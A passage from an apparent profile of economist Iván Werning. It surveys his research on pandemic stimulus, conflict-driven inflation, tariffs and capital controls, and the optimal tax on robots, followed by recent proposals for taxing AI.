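General stimulus is weaker than usual in such a slump. Government spending goes to businesses that are still open, whose workers have lost less and save more of what they get. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of government spending raises output by one dollar, with no further rounds of spending. Payments to laid-off workers are better value, because they replace insurance that people couldn't buy and also support demand. In the 2020 version of their paper, Guerrieri and colleagues concluded that closing the risky sectors and fully compensating their workers could give the best possible outcome.

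The paper also described a chain of business failures. If furniture shops close for lack of customers, their staff lose their incomes and there is one less thing to buy, so the original shock spreads. Baqaee and Farhi (2022), in *Supply and Demand in Disaggregated Keynesian Economies*, studied a more detailed network of industries and treated the pandemic as a mixture of supply and demand shocks. Both kinds can cause unemployment in their model, but supply shocks to particular sectors raise inflation, while falls in demand lower it. By 2025, the 2020 working paper had 560 citations on EconPapers (*Details about Iván Werning*), more than twice as many as any of his other work listed there.

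### Inflation as a quarrel

Milton Friedman's dictum that inflation is "always and everywhere a monetary phenomenon" leaves open how extra money leads a shop to raise its prices. In *Inflation is Conflict*, Lorenzoni and Werning (2023) argued that the immediate cause of inflation is disagreement over relative prices, the price of one thing in terms of another. When people take turns setting prices, each raises their own to make it higher relative to the others, and all prices go up.

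Their first model has one person who owns apples and another who owns bananas. They barter, and there is no money, credit or production. Prices are just numbers, and the ratio between them determines how many bananas buy an apple. Each person resets their price every second period, and each wants their own fruit to be dear. Suppose a one per cent rise in the price of a fruit cuts purchases by five per cent. In one version of the model, each owner then sets a price about 13 per cent above the other's:

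| Period | Who resets their price | Price of apples | Price of bananas | Price of an apple, in bananas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple owner | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 2 | Banana owner | 1.13 | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Apple owner | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 4 | Banana owner | 1.45 | 1.64 | 0.88 |

Neither owner gets ahead for more than one period, but both prices keep climbing.

Their second model replaces the fruit owners with workers, who set wages, and firms, who set prices. If the wage that workers want is higher, in terms of what it buys, than the wage firms want to pay, both wages and prices rise. The steady rate of inflation is

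λ_w λ_p / (λ_w + λ_p) × (g − f)

where g − f is the gap between the two desired wages, and λ_w and λ_p are how many times a year, on average, workers and firms reset their wages and prices. With a gap of 4 per cent and one reset a year on each side, inflation is 2 per cent, and the actual wage settles halfway between the two demands. If both sides reset twice a year, inflation is 4 per cent, although the disagreement is no bigger.

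Now suppose the country becomes poorer and both sides accept that wages must buy 4 per cent less. If wages and prices are reset equally often, prices rise by 2 per cent, wages fall by 2 per cent, and then both stop. Lorenzoni and Werning called this "adjustment" inflation. They proved that, unlike inflation caused by conflict, it cannot raise wages and prices at the same time or keep either rising indefinitely.

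Bob Rowthorn had set out the idea in 1977, and post-Keynesian economists, a minority school, had developed it since. Lorenzoni and Werning wanted to show mainstream economists that it fits mainstream models. An overheated economy or a large increase in the money supply can still be the underlying cause of inflation, for instance because workers ask for higher wages when jobs are plentiful.

In *Is Inflation Caused by Conflict?*, Cachanosky and Ocampo (2023) rejected both models. They argued that a price is what a buyer actually hands over for a good, so nobody in a barter economy can quote prices in an imaginary unit. Inflation, in their view, is a fall in the value of money, so it cannot happen in an economy without money. They also objected that nobody can observe the wages that workers and firms aspire to, so no evidence could refute the theory. They plotted inflation against money growth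 in 153 countries from 1997 to 2020 and found that high inflation almost always went with fast money growth, which they thought left little for conflict to explain.

The last objection fails because Lorenzoni and Werning allow that money growth can set off the conflict. But this also makes the complaint about testing hard to answer. If every cause of inflation works through conflict, economists cannot test the theory by observing high inflation. The theory's value depends on whether they find ways to measure what workers and firms want. Cachanosky and Ocampo also worried that governments would use the theory to justify wage and price controls. Lorenzoni and Werning had already written that no such policy follows without further assumptions.

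### Trade policy as a tax problem

Werning's work with Costinot began with capital controls, in a working paper with Lorenzoni that RePEc dates to 2011. In this and their later papers on trade policy, they approach tariffs much as Werning approaches income tax. They work out which pattern of trade and consumption would be best for a country's citizens, given how foreigners respond to prices, and then look for the taxes that would bring it about. A large country can gain from such taxes because it affects world prices. If it sells less abroad, its exports fetch more, much as a monopolist earns more by restricting supply.

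*A Theory of Capital Controls as Dynamic Terms-of-Trade Manipulation* (2014) applies this idea to borrowing, which is a trade of future goods for present ones. A country growing faster than the rest of the world gains by taxing capital inflows or subsidising outflows. In the simplest case, the country is a large borrower and lowers the interest rate it pays by borrowing less. These controls benefit the country at its lenders' expense, unlike Farhi and Werning's, which prevent recessions.

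*Comparative Advantage and Optimal Trade Policy* (2015), written with Dave Donaldson and Jonathan Vogel, examined whether a country should protect some industries more than others. It found that the best tariff is the same on all imports, but that export taxes should be highest on the goods in which the country has the greatest advantage. Foreigners will pay more for those goods, but would start making the others themselves if the price rose.

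The two then returned to Abba Lerner's 1936 theorem that a tax on all imports has the same effect as a tax on all exports. Suppose a country sells wheat and buys cloth, and a sack of wheat and a roll of cloth each cost $1 on the world market. A 25 per cent tariff raises the price of cloth at home to $1.25, so a roll costs one and a quarter sacks. If the government instead takes 20 cents of every dollar farmers earn abroad, wheat is worth 80 cents at home, and a roll of cloth again costs one and a quarter sacks. *Lerner Symmetry: A Modern Treatment* (2019) established how far this equivalence holds in economies with features Lerner left out, such as firms with market power.

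*Micro to Macro* (2020), with Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, allowed for differences between firms. An ideal import tax would fall most heavily on the most profitable foreign exporters, while export taxes would treat all domestic firms alike. In these models, other countries don't retaliate, so the results describe what one government could gain by acting alone and are not advice for a world where every government does the same. The partnership had meanwhile produced the paper on robots, which applies the same approach to a tax on technology.

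In 2025, with tariffs again central to American policy, Costinot and Werning released *How Tariffs Affect Trade Deficits*. A country runs a trade deficit when it spends more than it earns, so a tariff can shrink the deficit only by leading people to postpone spending. A permanent tariff makes imports more expensive every year, which gives people no obvious reason to wait. The effect depends on how much of the last dollar people spend goes on imports now and later. If it is 20 cents in both periods, a 10 per cent tariff raises the cost of spending that dollar by 2 per cent in both, so the deficit doesn't change. If it is 30 cents now, while the country is spending heavily, and 10 cents later, the cost rises by 3 per cent now and 1 per cent later, so people have a reason to wait and the deficit falls.

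Werning also wrote two papers that year with Guerrieri and Lorenzoni. *Global Price Shocks and International Monetary Coordination* deals with central banks that face the same rise in world prices. *Tariffs as Cost-Push Shocks* returns to the New Keynesian model, with firms that use imported parts. A tariff raises their costs, so the central bank can no longer have both stable prices and full employment. The best policy is to tolerate some extra inflation for a while, because stopping it completely would put too many people out of work.

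## How did he come to study robot taxes, and what did he conclude?

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2018) treated both robots and imports as new technologies that turn some goods into others and change what different workers earn. A firm can buy a robot instead of hiring a welder, and a country can export wheat and buy cloth abroad instead of weaving it. The theory of whether to tax robots, an idea Bill Gates had publicly suggested, therefore also applies to tariffs. They revised the paper in 2022, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2023. Its title refers to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century.

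### Why tax a robot?

The older argument against taxing robots comes from Diamond and Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government should not tax what firms sell to one another if it can tax every good and every kind of labour at a separate rate. If robots hurt welders, such a government can cut the tax on welders' wages and raise the tax on designers' wages. A robot tax would only reduce the output to be shared. This principle is called production efficiency, and in 1980 Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman applied it to trade, where it implies that tariffs should be zero.

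Under real income taxes, however, a welder and a designer who earn the same amount pay the same tax. In 1999 the economist Hisahiro Naito showed that in an economy with two kinds of worker and one income tax for both, the government may gain by distorting production. Costinot and Werning extended Naito's result to any number of kinds of worker and worked out how large a robot tax should be.

Suppose a welder makes $20 an hour and a designer $40. The designer can earn a welder's income, and pay a welder's tax, by working half as many hours. This temptation limits how much the government can tax designers. If robots then lower the welder's wage to $18 and raise the designer's to $45, the designer needs to work only 40 per cent of the welder's hours, so the temptation is stronger and redistribution is harder. A tax that leads firms to buy fewer robots partly reverses these wage changes. Costinot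 and Werning call this predistribution, because it changes what people earn before the income tax applies.

If robots had instead raised both wages by 10 per cent, to $22 and $44, the designer would still need half the hours. The temptation would be the same, and the best robot tax would be zero. This holds for any technology that raises or lowers all wages in the same proportion.

### A formula without welfare weights

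The size of a redistributive tax normally depends on how much the government values a dollar for the poor. Costinot and Werning (2022) avoided having to choose that value, as Werning had in his test for Pareto efficient income taxes. They considered a small cut in the number of robots, together with a change in the income tax that leaves people at every point in the income distribution as well off as before. Only the government's revenue can then change, so the value it places on a dollar for the poor makes no difference. If revenue rises, the robot tax was too low.

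In a slightly simplified form, the best tax is

t = sum of [τ × (x / R) × ε/(1 + ε) × g]

The sum runs over groups of workers from the lowest paid to the highest. For each group, τ is the marginal income tax rate, x is total earnings and ε is the labour supply elasticity. R is the whole economy's spending on robots. The last term, g, is the percentage by which the wage gap widens when the number of robots rises by one per cent. The wage gap is the percentage by which a worker's hourly pay exceeds that of the worker just below.

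The term ε/(1 + ε) measures how much less people work when wage gaps widen. In the simplest version of the model, with an elasticity of 0.5, a worker's advantage in well-being over the next-lower-paid worker is proportional to the wage gap times the cube of the hours worked. If the gap widens by 3 per cent, hours must fall by about 1 per cent to keep that advantage the same. The adjusted income tax reduces hours by this amount, so people earn less and the government collects less. The buyer of a robot ignores this lost revenue, much as a factory owner may ignore smoke, and Costinot and Werning compare their tax to one on pollution.

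The government's values still affect the robot tax, but they do so through the income tax. A government that cares more about the poor sets higher marginal rates, so it loses more revenue when people work less and should tax robots more. With no income tax, the formula gives no robot tax.

The formula also requires knowing only how robots affect the distribution of wages, not which tasks they take over. In *Should we tax robots?*, an article for MIT News, Dizikes (2022) reports that Werning saw this as the paper's advance in method, but added that "we're asking a lot from that empirical work".

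The shortcut can leave out individual losses, because the formula tracks positions in the wage distribution and not the people who hold them. If a welder drops from the middle to the bottom while somebody else moves up to the middle, the distribution may look the same as before, in which case the welder's loss adds nothing to the tax.

### A worked example

Costinot and Werning also modelled a simple economy in which better-paid workers use machines more. In it, machines make up about 2 per cent of output, the income tax is 27 per cent and the labour supply elasticity is 0.5. Each 10 per cent increase in machines widens wage gaps by 0.05 per cent.

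Suppose this economy produces $100 billion a year, of which $2 billion goes to machines and $98 billion to workers. Adding 10 per cent more machines costs $200 million. This widens wage gaps by 0.05 per cent and reduces work by a third of that, which cuts earnings by about $16 million. At a tax rate of 27 per cent, the government loses about $4.4 million, or 2.2 per cent of the machines' price including tax. The best tax on machines equals this loss as a share of their price before tax, which is about 2.3 per cent.

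This answer assumes that 27 per cent is the income tax the government wants, given its values. (The formula for that rate is one that Scheuer and Werning had also used for superstars.) The answer can change enormously if the government wants a different income tax but cannot have it:

| What the government wants | Income tax it would choose | Best machine tax if it can also change the income tax | Best machine tax if the income tax must stay at 27% |
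|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 0% | 0% | −11.4% (a subsidy) |
| As much redistribution as a 27% income tax implies | 27% | 2.28% | 2.26% |
| To help only the poorest | 63% | 5.4% | 125.6% |

A tax of more than 100 per cent makes sense here only as a poor substitute for a higher income tax. Changing the machine tax alone does little good, with gains orders of magnitude smaller than those from changing the income tax too. Werning made the same point to Dizikes, objecting to people who discuss taxes on robots and trade "as if they are our only tools for redistribution".

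Trade economists have often made that assumption about tariffs. Costinot and Werning also derived a formula that does use welfare weights, and several of these economists' theories are special cases of it. One is Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's 1994 model of lobbying, in which an industry that lobbies successfully gets a tariff. In Costinot and Werning's terms, the government gives that industry's workers a higher welfare weight.

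### Why the tax may fall as machines improve

In the simple economy, the best tax on robots falls as they get cheaper, even though cheaper robots always increase inequality there. This is true even if the government cares only about the poorest.

The tax depends on the harm that one more machine does. As machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and a 10 per cent increase then means many more machines than it used to. If it still widens wage gaps by only 0.05 per cent, each machine does less harm. Growing inequality pushes the other way, because it leads the government to raise the income tax, so that it loses more revenue when people work less. The formula for the simple economy gives these results:

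| Machines' share of output | Widening of wage gaps from 10% more machines | Income tax | Best machine tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05% | 27% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 0.05% | 27% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 0.05% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 0.10% | 40% | 3.3% |

As the last row shows, the result depends on how the response of wage gaps changes as machines improve. In Costinot and Werning's economy, that response shrinks, so the tax falls. If it doubled instead, the tax would rise. They proved their result for one example and wrote only that taxes "may" decrease. Whether the tax would fall in a real economy depends on how wages respond to the next generation of machines, which nobody can measure in advance.

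In the first draft, Costinot and Werning (2018) went further and concluded that inequality gives a government no reason to discourage invention. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to make, and an invention cuts this to $90,000. The government can raise the robot tax by $10,000. Firms then pay the same price as before and buy the same number of robots, so wages don't change, but the government collects an extra $10,000 per robot. There may be a better response, but this one is enough to show that the country can gain.

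When Werning presented the paper at an MIT seminar, MIT IDE's *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (2019) reported the conclusion as a warning that taxing developers would impede innovation. The argument in the draft is instead that a tax on the use of robots already deals with inequality, so a tax on inventing them would add nothing. This argument holds only if the government adjusts the tax on use as technology changes. The 2022 draft leaves this result out.

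### The estimates

To put numbers into the formula, Costinot and Werning used a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared American local labour markets that adopted industrial robots at different rates between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent, and the effect differed between low and high earners. For trade they used a similar study of Chinese imports. The results changed between drafts:

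| Draft | Labour supply elasticity | Tax on robots | Tax on Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| September 2018 | 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| September 2018 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 0.11% |
| April 2022, main estimate | 0.5 | 4.28% | 0.07% |
| April 2022, range of estimates | 0.5, with variations | 3.83–6.42% | 0.02–0.19% |

The highest robot tax figure in the 2022 draft assumes that a pay rise doesn't change how much people work overall, because feeling richer makes them want more free time. The lowest uses the tax rates people effectively face instead of those written in law. When Dizikes gave the 2018 range of 1 to 3.7 per cent in December 2022, the journal had already put the final paper, Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, online. The final paper's abstract gives no percentages.

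All these figures are small, but some are more reliable than others. In the main 2022 estimate for robots, more than 60 per cent of the tax comes from a single step in the wage distribution, between the 70th and 80th percentiles. When Costinot and Werning smoothed out such steps, they got a tax of 4.5 or 5.4 per cent, so the total doesn't depend much on that one.

The estimate for imports is less reliable. The step from the 85th to the 90th percentile alone would justify a tariff of about 1.4 per cent, while the next step would justify an import subsidy of about 1.1 per cent. Large effects of opposite sign like these mostly cancel out, leaving a tariff of 0.07 per cent. Costinot and Werning attributed the gap between the robot tax and the tariff to spending. Americans spent about nine times as much on Chinese imports as on robots, so each dollar of imports affected wages less. That explains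 only part of the gap, because the robot tax is about 60 times the tariff, and the cancelling accounts for the rest.

A robot tax of this size would also raise very little money. In the 2022 draft, American workers earn 245 times as much as firms spend on robots, so a 4.28 per cent tax would bring in about $17 for every $100,000 that workers earn. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of the debate, mentions sceptics who think that taxes on automation are hard to define and administer. That seems a serious objection when the tax would raise so little. The survey proposes separate taxes for separate harms instead.

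Werning told Dizikes that he and Costinot hadn't known what they would find, and that all the ingredients for a big tax had been there. He called people who want a steep robot tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". He also said that the tax was in single digits "for now". That qualification is sensible because the wage data end in 2007 and cover only industrial robots.

### From robots to AI

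Economists who study other harms from automation recommend different taxes. In *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a robot tax should be temporary. In their model, people choose their skills, but today's routine workers can no longer move into other kinds of work, so the government should tax robots only until those workers retire. In Costinot and Werning's model, workers can't change their skills, so the case for a tax has no end date.

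Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi made a case for slowing automation that doesn't depend on a wish to redistribute. People who lose their jobs to machines take time to find new work and often can't borrow enough to get by in the meantime. Firms ignore this when they automate, so they do it too fast. A formula based on positions in the wage distribution can miss this harm, because it falls on particular people during a difficult few years.

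*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also describes firms that automate too much, and finds that a tax on their profits wouldn't stop them. Suppose a firm makes $110 if it automates and $100 if it doesn't. A 20 per cent profit tax leaves it with $88 or $80, so it still automates. A $12 tax on the machine leaves it with $98 or $100, so it doesn't. Only the tax on the machine changes the firm's choice, although people often treat taxes on robots and taxes on capital income as the same policy.

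AI may also affect different workers than earlier automation did. Earlier automation widened the wage gap between routine workers and others, but AI seems to be narrowing it, according to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026). Costinot and Werning's formula would imply a subsidy for a technology that narrows wage gaps. But the 2026 paper finds that a tax on AI becomes desirable once cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon.

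*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) analyzes a tax on the workers whom AI helps, set just high enough to protect the wages of those AI can replace. As AI becomes more productive, this tax first rises and then falls, whereas the tax on machines in Costinot and Werning's example falls from the start.

A larger difference is that robot makers in Costinot and Werning's model earn no profits, so all the inequality is between workers, not between workers and the machines' owners. Their formula also includes only lost taxes on wages. If AI shrank total wages relative to spending on machines, the formula would give an ever smaller tax, however rich the owners became.

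Korinek and Lockwood (2026) studied that kind of economy in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They would replace lost wage taxes mainly with consumption taxes, as long as people still consume most of what AI produces. These could include a tax on robot services that households buy, or on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would not tax a factory's robots or a company's computing power, because that would discourage investment. This is close to the old principle of production efficiency, which Costinot and Werning had found a small reason to break.

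Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly only at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. In their simplest model, the best rate at that stage is about 4 per cent. It is close to Costinot and Werning's 4.28 per cent only by coincidence. Korinek and Lockwood's rate depends on how patient people are and applies every year to the whole stock of AI capital, while Costinot and Werning's applies once, to the price of a robot.

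*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists other proposals, including taxes on AI chips, on wealth and on all income from capital. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner considered such taxes in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), without citing Costinot and Werning. In the most disruptive of their four scenarios, all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. They estimated that the government would collect about 15 per cent of this extra income, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9 per cent on that group's income. They discussed higher taxes on capital and public ownership of businesses as possible responses.

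Because nobody knows which scenario will occur, Dynan and colleagues were interested in policies that would be useful in several of them. One was wage insurance, which the United States used to offer to some older workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. A welder who went from $1,000 a week to $700 would get $150 a week, whatever had happened to the wage distribution.
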